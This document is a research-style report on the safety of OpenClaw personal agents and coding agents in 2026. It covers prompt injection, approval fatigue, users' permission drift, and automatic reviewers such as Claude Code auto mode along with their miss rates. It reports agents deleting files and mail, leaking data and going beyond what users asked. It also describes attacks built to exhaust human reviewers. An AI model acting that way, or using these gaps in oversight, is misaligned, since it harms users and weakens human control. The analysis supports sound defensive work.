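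In his April talk, *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said OpenClaw was receiving 16.6 reports a day. Many looked machine-written and few included a usable fix, but someone still had to read each one carefully. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described the same burden on other projects in March.

The maintainers responded with written rules. Their security policy defines whom the agent is supposed to trust and which behaviour is intended, and they could cite it when they closed a report. OpenClaw's *Security Triage* allows them to close a report only if it duplicates another, does not apply to the released program, falls outside the policy, or concerns a flaw that they fixed before any affected release. A fix that exists only in unreleased code is not enough, which keeps maintainers from declaring a flaw fixed while users are still exposed to it.

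"Invalid" therefore often meant that the program was working as designed, even if the design left users at risk. A copy of the policy lists exposure to the public internet and prompt injection as out of scope, although a few flaws that made injection easier did become advisories. If an agent forwards a password-reset link to a stranger, its owner suffers a real loss, but there may be no advisory for it. The project's choice is understandable, because no patch can make a model immune to prompt injection, but it means the advisories largely omit two of the most serious risks to ordinary users.

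Steinberger's dispute with the research paper *Agents of Chaos* was about the same question. Twenty researchers had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had used administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, and had presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He has a point about the administrator rights and disabled guardrails, but a new installation did run commands on the host without approval, and its sandbox was off.

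The maintainers also had to handle thousands of pull requests and issues, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Some contributors ran automated systems that opened hundreds at once. Steinberger called the pull requests "prompt requests". The team began asking contributors for evidence that they had thought about the change, such as screenshots, tests and the transcript of their conversation with the agent. The maintainers used AI tools to help review the code, and often rewrote a promising submission themselves instead of sending it back.

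The project had displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes it had accepted, and maintainers used these as a shortcut for deciding whom to trust. The shortcut failed when some people copied other contributors' pull requests to earn badges. A newcomer with a good record might therefore have been advertising a product, as one company did, or building credibility for an attack.

Users resisted some of the fixes. The maintainers told GitHub that they got complaints when they tightened limits on the agent's workspace, but risked security incidents if they loosened them. Steinberger wrote that hardening had taken some features away from ordinary users, mostly to guard against threats that arise when several people share an agent. Someone running one agent on one Mac mini lost convenience for little benefit, and so had a reason to look for the setting that restored the old behaviour.

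### What voluntary reports leave out

Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). It included a screenshot and a joke, and the victim was an AI safety director. If the same thing had happened to someone outside AI, that person might have told only a few friends, and the project would have had less reason to add "do not do that" to its stop phrases that week.

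A quiet leak is less likely to be reported, because its victim may never find out. The owners whose keys were in Moltbook's database saw nothing unusual on their screens. Near misses are underreported too, because someone who stops a bad command in time has lost nothing and has little to post about.

This can make the rarer harm look like the more common one. Leaks are plainly harder to notice than an emptying inbox, so fewer victims report them. In an invented example, agents delete the mail of 50 people and leak the data of 1,000. If a fifth of those who lost mail post about it, but only one in 200 of those whose data leaked notice and post, the public sees ten stories about deletion and five about leaks. Deletion then looks twice as common as leaking, although it affected one-twentieth as many people.

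Incident databases don't correct for this, since they mostly collect what the press has covered. The OECD's monitor gathers its cases automatically from news reports. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue on 18 June, almost four months after her post, and based it on a single news article. Security companies correct for it in part, because they look for problems that users haven't noticed, as Wiz and Koi did. But they also sell protection against those problems, which gives them a reason to publish alarming totals. They also tend to look at what they can scan from outside.

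Even a complete list of accidents would not show how risky OpenClaw was for a typical user, because nobody knows how many people were running it. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each, and Wiz found that anyone could register more with a simple script. *ASTELD* repeats reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, but such scans don't detect gateways that their owners kept local. They miss the people who followed the guides, so nobody can compare how often those people and other users came to harm.

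## January to July 2026: what users advised and what they did

Many people ran OpenClaw without making the news, and we can learn little about them from the famous accidents. A lot of them wrote about it on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, and two studies from autumn 2026 analysed what they wrote. One collected the safety advice users gave each other, and the other collected their accounts of using the agent.

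### 543 pieces of advice

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 in 13 subreddits related to OpenClaw. Two language models read every post and agreed on 1,218 that might concern security. The researchers checked those by hand and kept 162 that described a concrete security problem.

The advice came from the 1,787 comments under those posts. A language model picked out 462 comments that might contain suggestions, and human readers found something a user could act on in 315 of them. Those 315 comments contained 543 suggestions, which the researchers sorted into seven kinds.

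| Kind of advice | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 27% | Give the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests |
| Isolation | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only access, or in a virtual machine |
| Monitoring and records | 14% | Keep a trace of what the agent did |
| Care with skills and plugins | 12% | Write your own skills and don't trust the public registry |
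| Handling of credentials | 10% | Keep real credentials out of experimental setups |
| Human approval | 10% | Have the agent ask before it changes anything |
| Network restrictions | 10% | Keep the agent's controls off the public internet |

The winter hardening guides had agreed most on where to run the agent and who could connect to it. Reddit commenters more often discussed what the agent could access once it was running. That is encouraging, because limiting access still helps after the owner connects a mailbox, when a container offers little protection.

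The 10% figure for human approval needs more caution because a count of suggestions doesn't separate instructions given in the chat from approval settings that the program enforces. One commenter quoted in the study has the agent check with its owner before each change, which sounds like a chat instruction, like the one that failed for Summer Yue.

### How the advice compares with the bug reports

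Akhond and colleagues also collected 358 GitHub issues that the OpenClaw project had labelled as security-related, and kept 180 that described a concrete problem. They sorted the problems in the posts and issues using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of types of software flaw. This produced 521 entries, 329 from Reddit and 192 from GitHub. Each entry records a weakness that someone described, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit it.

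Reddit posts described about two weaknesses each on average, and GitHub issues about one. Reddit users tended to describe a whole installation. One user, for example, complained of an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and missing logs. GitHub users usually reported one flaw in the code. Reddit users who raised prompt injection worried about malicious emails and web pages, while GitHub issues about it more often described a specific failure to check input.

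Poor access control was the largest category in the combined data, with 35% of the entries, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18%) and injection (17%). Gaps in monitoring, such as missing logs and alerts, made up only 3.5% of the entries, but 14% of the suggestions concerned monitoring. People probably notice missing logs only after something else has gone wrong, so they report that problem and advise everyone to keep logs.

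Some changes to the software matched the users' advice. In one GitHub issue, users could not easily see which actions were waiting for their approval, and the fix added a page that displayed them. In another, poor records had made prompt injection harder to detect, and the developers improved the logging. By the time of the study, 137 of the 180 issues were closed, although issues can be closed without being fixed.

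The paper concludes that OpenClaw's developers should build in these protections instead of leaving them to users. It argues that users kept recommending the same precautions because the program's own safeguards were missing or weak. That is at least partly right, since the sandbox and approval prompts were both off by default. But the same advice would recur in any forum that new people keep joining, even if the program were well designed.

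The most common advice, to limit what an agent can access, is also among the hardest to build in. Developers can ship a program with its sandbox turned on, but they can't decide which mailbox a user connects or create a restricted GitHub token in the user's account. They could make limited access easier to choose, for instance by asking for read-only access first, but the user would still have to choose it.

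### What users said about their own agents

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger body of text in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They searched Reddit for OpenClaw's current and earlier names between 31 January and 26 April, and found about 1.1 million posts and comments. (In their paper and in the figures below, "posts" includes comments.) A language model selected those in which people described their own use of the agent or attempts to use it, and 73,093 remained after a second round of machine coding.

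The model labeled each post with one value the writer cared about, such as privacy or cost, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the concern was "met" or "not met". The researchers had defined 21 such values in six groups, drawing on Value Sensitive Design, an approach for studying which human values a technology supports or hinders.

| Group | What the posts were about | Met |
|---|---|---|
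| Autonomous Operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what it does | 53.9% |
| Affordable Operation | The money and resources it uses | 47.9% |
| Dependable Operation | Whether it works consistently and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded Reach | What it may access, and who controls that access | 44.4% |
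| Equitable Access | Who is able to use it at all | 42.8% |

Of the paper's groups of posts, Bounded Reach and Reviewability matter most for safety. Bounded Reach includes security, privacy and authority over one's own data, while Reviewability includes transparency, accountability, informed consent and human control. Based on the paper's percentages, each group had slightly more than 7,000 posts, about a tenth of the sample.

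The 44.4% figure reflects what users wrote and does not measure how many were safe. A post counted as "not met" if the writer described a value as threatened or unavailable, even if nothing had happened. One user was "afraid to connect" the agent to company data, and a post like that counts against OpenClaw even though its writer was being careful. Conversely, a user who didn't know their agent was leaking passwords might have written a contented post about how well it kept projects separate.

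The rates are more useful for comparing kinds of concern. Some parts of the agent attracted complaints whatever the writer cared about, so Ma and colleagues calculated an expected rate for each group, assuming its posts matched the average for the parts they discussed. People who wrote about what the agent could access (Bounded Reach) were unusually worried, with a rate 10.8 percentage points below expected, the largest shortfall of the six groups. Reviewability was 6.5 points below. People who wrote about what the agent did for them (Autonomous Operation) were unusually pleased, with a rate 17 points above expected.

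### Some widened access, others set limits first

To help explain the numbers, one of the researchers read a sample of 240 excerpts, 40 from each group. In Autonomous Operation, the satisfied group, users "kept widening what the agent could touch". One was arranging to give the agent a phone number and access to a debit card. Another wrote that the "biggest unlock" had been letting the agent improve its own environment. A third had it build a script that paid for parking at the times they used to get tickets.

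In the excerpts on Bounded Reach, users decided what the agent could access before they gave it any work. One ran it on a server rented through Amazon's Lightsail to keep it away from personal files. Another created a separate virtual machine for each agent, and a third handled internal material only with models running at home. A user whose agent had refused a stranger's request credited precautions taken in advance.

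People still got useful work done within these limits. Among the Bounded Reach posts that mentioned how well a task had gone, the writer's concern was met in 76% of cases, compared with 11% among those that mentioned exposure to risk. Most of the risk posts in the sample described access the user had granted, and few described harm that followed.

The finding that users widened their agents' access is the weaker of the two. It rests on one person's reading of 40 excerpts, and the paper gives no count of those that described widening. One of the two users it quotes at length had only asked how to let the agent open programs and search the web, and may never have granted that access. It is also unclear whether success led people to grant more access, or whether people who granted more from the start achieved more and were more pleased as a result.

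The study didn't track individual users across posts, so it doesn't show whether those who set limits at installation later relaxed them. This would be especially useful to know because extra access could undo the benefit of their precautions.

### Gates, records and requests

In the Reviewability posts, some users described keeping control of the agent as almost effortless, while others found it exhausting. Ma and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by distinguishing three things that people usually group together as human oversight.

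A gate is a boundary that the user sets once and that holds without anyone watching, such as a token that can read mail but not send it. A record, such as a log, lets the user check afterwards what the agent did. A request, such as an ordinary approval prompt, needs an answer while the agent is still working.

Gates and records need no attention during a run, and the users who described them seemed fairly content. Requests caused the trouble, mainly when the agent asked about something the user had already settled or asked where nobody could answer. One Mac mini owner wanted the agent to stop asking for permission "to do things I am asking it to do", and another user found a task stalled waiting for approval of a command already on the allowlist. A user running OpenClaw on a machine without a screen found that the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorize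 each step.

The paper therefore recommends that approvals last as long as the user intended, and that requests arrive through the chat app where the user already talks to the agent. Neither change makes users answer more carefully, and an approval that lasts too long becomes auto-approval.

Posts about approval steps and other points where a person could intervene had a met rate of 67.7%, compared with 54.6% for the whole sample, so people did not object to approval as such. Posts that mentioned the work of supervising the agent had a met rate of 29.4%, and the rate was below 50% in all six groups. The researchers take this as a sign that supervision is a burden that comes with delegating anything to an agent. Some of the pattern comes from their categories, though, because people seldom mention the effort of watching an agent except to complain about it. One would therefore expect low rates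 in any group.

Gates and requests also overlap more than the definitions suggest. The paper's example of a gate is a user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". The user set that rule in advance, but every message then waited for a decision, as it would with an approval prompt. The rule was tolerable because the decision came once, at the end of the work, and concerned the one step that couldn't be undone. The point at which a person has to decide may therefore matter more than whether the rule counts as a gate or a request.

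The distinction still helps in reading the advice that Akhond and colleagues collected. Least privilege, isolation, careful handling of credentials and network restrictions are mostly gates, and together they make up 64% of the suggestions. Monitoring, which mostly involves records, makes up 14%, and human approval makes up 10%. So commenters mainly recommended precautions that don't need the user's attention while the agent works. This suits an agent that activates every half hour, because gates work even when the user is asleep.

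Gates also have drawbacks. Ma and colleagues write that checking before or after a run "cost nothing", but this is true only of attention during the run. Lucktemberg had estimated seven to nine hours for his full set of precautions. A gate can also fail without the user noticing, as the sandbox did for anyone who misread its settings, whereas requests that keep interrupting are hard to miss. A record of a sent email doesn't help the user get it back.

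### What the two studies can't see

Neither study observed how anyone had set up an agent. People who recommend a virtual machine on Reddit may not use one, and those who say they do may have shared a documents folder with it. The studies also can't measure harm, because Akhond and colleagues collected concerns and advice, and Ma and colleagues collected descriptions of experience, in which a fear of harm and an actual loss can receive the same label.

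Papers can also repeat users' claims without checking them. Ma and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone on the internet reach the gateway, and the paper then treats this as fact. Accounts of the default conflicted, and a Reddit post is not enough evidence to show which was right.

The two studies used language models in different ways, so their likely errors differ. Akhond and colleagues used them only to discard irrelevant text, and people read everything that remained. To check whether the models had discarded anything important, the researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security posts. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. Across the roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be some 360 missed posts, more than twice as many as the study kept. The researchers rightly call their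 counts a lower bound.

In the larger study, a model called GPT-5 mini labeled 73,093 posts, too many for people to check in full. Six people reviewed a sample of 400 and agreed with the model's choice of value 94% of the time. However, they could see its answer before giving their own, and if they left a box blank, the model's label stood. They had also used the same 400 posts to develop the definitions. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 6%, particularly for rare values. On a measure that gives rare and common values equal weight, the model scored only 0.64 out of 1. The broad contrast between 77% for Autonomous Operation and 44% for Bounded Reach would remain even if many labels were wrong, but a difference of two or three points might not.

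Repeat posters are a problem for both studies. Ma and colleagues had no reliable way to tell which posts came from the same person, and they warn that their percentages describe posts, not users. Akhond and colleagues don't report how many people wrote the 315 comments. If one enthusiast recommended Docker in thirty threads, those would count as thirty suggestions. A norm depends on how many people hold an expectation, so repeated posts by one person add little evidence of one.

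Some of the posts may not come from ordinary users. Ma and colleagues print 24 excerpts as typical of their themes. Two of them, filed under different themes, mention the same oddly named product, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". One credits it with cutting eight hours of weekly work to 45 minutes, and the other presents it as the solution after three failed installations. Both could easily be advertisements. The model had instructions to leave out generic promotion, but an advertisement written as a personal story would pass, and a post written by someone's agent might too.

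Security was a minor topic in both datasets. Akhond and colleagues kept about one post in 150. The share looks much higher in the larger study, which put a tenth of posts in Bounded Reach, but that group includes any remark about privacy or ownership, and the study also counted comments. In the same study, 72% of posts were about whether the agent worked, what it could do for its owner or what it cost. A newcomer who browsed these forums for an evening might have seen no safety advice.

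### Did anyone enforce the advice?

Hundreds of safety suggestions amount to a norm in Bicchieri's sense only if some people also expect censure for ignoring them. Evidence of that expectation would include moderators acting against unsafe setups, or users scolding each other for them.

Neither Reddit study helps much here, because both excluded the kinds of remarks in which a rebuke would appear. Akhond and colleagues discarded jokes and vague opinions, but people on forums usually express disapproval through mockery. Ma and colleagues kept only posts about the writer's own use, which would have excluded a remark about somebody else's reckless installation. A researcher could search the 1,787 comments for criticism, which neither paper does.

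A third study, Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), did look for enforcement, but among AI agents. It examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook, the social network for agents. Posts with words such as "run", "use" or "must" drew a higher share of replies with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Manik and Wang call these replies norm enforcement. The replies are not evidence of how human users treated each other, and they are weak evidence even about agents, because the study matched keywords, assumed that agents had written everything, and did not observe whether any agent changed its behavior.

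The surviving discussions among people contain firm advice and some disapproval. In late January, eric-burel told Hacker News readers to "turn sandbox on immediately". Otherwise, he wrote, they were installing an "LLM controlled RCE", a program that lets a language model run commands on their computer remotely. One reply said that trusting OpenClaw's own sandbox would be the real mistake, and another recommended a virtual machine. All three commenters favored isolation but disagreed about what counted as enough, so a beginner who turned on the built-in sandbox would have satisfied the first but not the second.

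On 3 April, kykeonaut (2026) shared a harsher warning on Hacker News, a post from a subreddit for system administrators, under the title *If you're running OpenClaw, you probably got hacked in the last week*. Steinberger replied that the flaw was real but that a random chat message could not take over every installation. An earlier fix had covered one way of approving a new device. A second way, a chat command, didn't pass on the permissions of the person asking, and the program let the request through when that information was missing. Elsewhere on the forum, at least one commenter wrote that anyone who had trusted their router to protect the gateway probably shouldn't be using OpenClaw. The commenter was criticizing a type of user, and a particular person might have felt the disapproval more.

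OpenClaw had people who could enforce rules. OpenClaw's (2026) community policies, which the project published on GitHub on 28 February, describe volunteer moderators for its Discord server, rules, a guide to handling incidents and an appeals process. A later version also assigns staff to run the subreddits r/OpenClaw and r/Clawdbot. The staff's listed duties include keeping discussions in order, dealing with trouble in voice chats and answering support questions. Neither version assigns anyone to check how members run their agents or to remove posts that recommend a dangerous setup. Helpers may well have raised these issues while answering questions, but that would have been advice rather than enforcement.

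The clearest case of enforcement concerned cryptocurrency, not unsafe agents. According to Digital Watch's *Strict ban on crypto references introduced by OpenClaw*, the Discord server banned all mention of cryptocurrency after scammers took over the project's old accounts and promoted a fake token. A user was then removed for mentioning Bitcoin's block height, which he had wanted to use as a clock in a benchmark. Steinberger later offered to let him back in. Everyone who heard the story learned that the ban was enforced, even against someone who meant no harm.

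No comparable story seems to have circulated about a member losing access, or even standing, for running an agent without a sandbox. The difference may depend on who bears the loss, which would fit Bicchieri's account. A fake token can cheat hundreds of strangers, while an agent without a sandbox mostly endangers its owner's files. A better test would be how users treated someone who had recommended a malicious skill to others, but neither Reddit study reports this.

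## 2026: why users give agents more permission over time

Users rarely criticized each other for running agents without limits, and everyday use gave them several reasons to loosen their initial limits. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, chiefly Claude Code, which asked for approval by default for most of this period. OpenClaw doesn't ask by default, so these reasons mainly affect which accounts its users connect and whether they keep an approval step they have turned on.

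### Prompts that people stop reading

Prompt fatigue, also called approval fatigue, is the loss of attention caused by too many permission requests. It predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s in which few people read or understood the permission screens when installing software, and many accepted any consent box that looked familiar.

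Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but plans are more open to revision than single commands.

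Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and people guarding their own work would probably do better.

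Some permission prompts are hard to answer well, even for users who read them closely. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Auto-approval was a factor in 80 reports. These counts come from public complaints and security reports, so they can't show how often auto-approval causes problems.

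Developers admit to some of this inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". The survey answers were not entirely consistent, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

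Attackers could exploit the habit too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Waiting defeats the purpose

Users of coding agents complained about the delay in 2025 and still did in 2026. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything.

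Users can avoid permission prompts without choosing YOLO mode. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. Someone tired of approving the same test script might allow all Python commands, but a Python script can also delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

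This kind of drift is hard for a user to notice. Each rule removes one annoyance and seems reasonable when the user writes it, and the program doesn't prompt the user to review it months later. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Sandboxes create similar friction. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work, for instance because it blocked a test suite or a build. Many coding agents then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether.

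### Success breeds trust

Checking an agent's work starts to feel pointless after it has done the same job well many times. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This is partly sensible, since a record of good work is evidence of reliability.

A run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels, though, when the danger is a rare and serious mistake. An agent that makes such a mistake on 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 100 tasks without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A hundred successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, and at that rate someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see a serious mistake every few days. The calculation also applies only if the next tasks resemble the earlier ones, and they did not when Summer Yue moved her agent from a test inbox to her real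 one.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. They built it after surveying 21 experienced engineers, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at important milestones rather than constantly. In their tests, a simulated developer who had approved at least 90% of requests was marked as preferring fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of requests and would pass that threshold, as would people who approve requests without reading them. The agent also takes into account how carefully a developer reviews changes, and it lets developers withdraw a permission. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that designers shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

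### Keeping up with other users

People also see others running agents more freely than they do. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a post on an enthusiast's blog, reports that even Anthropic's engineers were intervening less. It then teases readers with the question "And you're still approving every file read?", which makes careful users seem behind. The audience at Simon Willison's 2025 talk had already cheered his advice to always skip permissions.

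The companies that sell agents encourage this view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI promotes a similar idea, as does Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. When Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default, it also showcased customers such as Nuro, where research agents work overnight and hand over finished code in the morning.

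It is hard to measure how much any of this changes behaviour. The closest evidence is a survey of 203 developers that Wu, Wermke and colleagues ran in August and September and reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others agreed somewhat more often that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect), and it concerned approving code, not giving agents permission to act. This pressure has the least support of those described so far.

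### Knowing the risks did not mean checking more

In the same survey, Wu and colleagues mainly examined whether developers who check an agent's code also check what it does. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. They asked how often people approved each of seven types of action without close review, and counted those who answered "often" or "very often".

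| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 130 of 203 (64%) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no incident or concern | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The 64% figure combines seven types of action. The share was much lower for any single type, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Someone who approves web searches without checking them but reads every deletion request would still count towards the 64%.

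Careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely than others to approve actions without a close look. The sample is small, so the two habits may still be related. The data are compatible with careful reviewers having anywhere from less than half the odds of the others to 1.4 times the odds. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

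More surprisingly, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a concerning practice, had about three times the odds of often approving something without close review. Heavier use, at least as Wu and colleagues measured it, explains little of the difference, even though heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of more prompts. When the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had recruited them, the odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. The survey didn't count prompts, though, and two people who both use an agent every day may face ten or two hundred.

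Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who approve freely may see more go wrong. The question covered concerning practices as well as incidents, so some respondents may have been thinking of their own projects. Others may have shifted from approving actions to watching the agent work, which 57% of the sample said they did. Developers who granted more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, so the survey gives no sign that their agents were better protected, although the researchers did not ask about lists of pre-approved commands.

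These results suggest that accident reports alone do little to change how people answer prompts, which fits the 2025 survey in which most users of auto-approval already understood the risk. They don't show that hearing about accidents makes people careless, and one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The evidence is also limited in ordinary ways, because the developers described their own habits and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones.

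### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Usage records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Anthropic looked at how people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 used it as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased too. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

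Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent work and step in, instead of checking each action beforehand. A user who approves every step can correct the agent at the next prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to correct a mistake while the agent works. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less.

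The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but they still interrupted only about 9% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase may come from harder tasks, which need more human input.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent are mostly managing the quality of its work. Watching does little to stop a single bad deletion, which may be over before anyone can react. Anthropic's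 account of a change in oversight is plausible, but the new kind of oversight gives less protection against actions that can't be undone.

Individual users also may not have changed as much as the averages suggest. The study covered roughly five months of use, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more permissive from the start, while more cautious people may have used the program less or stopped using it. And because Claude Code asked for permission by default, new users who changed that setting could only make it more permissive.

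*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests using review times and approval rates to detect fading attention. People have probably stopped thinking about their decisions if they spend less and less time on each review but approve at the same rate, or if they spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. These measurements would help distinguish users who watch their agents from those who just leave them running.

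### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Developers have responded to prompt fatigue mainly by asking users for approval less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex option that sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. The sandbox itself stays the same. In OpenAI's internal use, sessions stopped for a human about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approved around 99% of requests. After a refusal, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time, according to OpenAI. These figures show that the system rarely interrupts work, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

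Zhong and colleagues instead tried to make mistakes reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. The system asks the user only before sensitive access, such as reading a login key, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user. A tired user could still accept all the changes at the end without reviewing them.

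Anthropic explains how auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, decides:

1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, without further review.
2. For everything else, a reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, the model reasons about the case more carefully before making a final decision.
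4. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the human back.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

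In its first published tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a project's history.

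Auto mode looks much better when compared with people. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

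Anthropic makes the product, but the effect it found is large enough that auto mode would probably still do better than the typical user even after a generous allowance for half-hearted testers. But Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company has in effect bet that such people are rare by making auto mode the default, although it still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

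### What may differ with a personal agent

People who use personal agents probably pay little attention to prompts, as users of coding agents do, since researchers had already found this inattention in people who had never used an agent. Their trust probably also grows as the agent succeeds, as suggested by the behavior of Reddit users who kept widening OpenClaw's access. The habit of watching and interrupting the agent is less likely to carry over, because a programmer can test the result and is often at the desk while the agent works, whereas OpenClaw may act while its owner is asleep.

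Programmers who answer surveys may also be more guarded than OpenClaw users. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but many OpenClaw users do.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, none of whom had used OpenClaw before, complete five tasks with it, using invented documents and a test email account. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, but between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10.

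All 20 noted that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them first. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused. The researchers call this "delegation regret", which is regret over an action the user hadn't authorized, or had expected to confirm, even if the agent did it well. The email task also had the lowest success score, so disappointment with the writing may have contributed to the regret.

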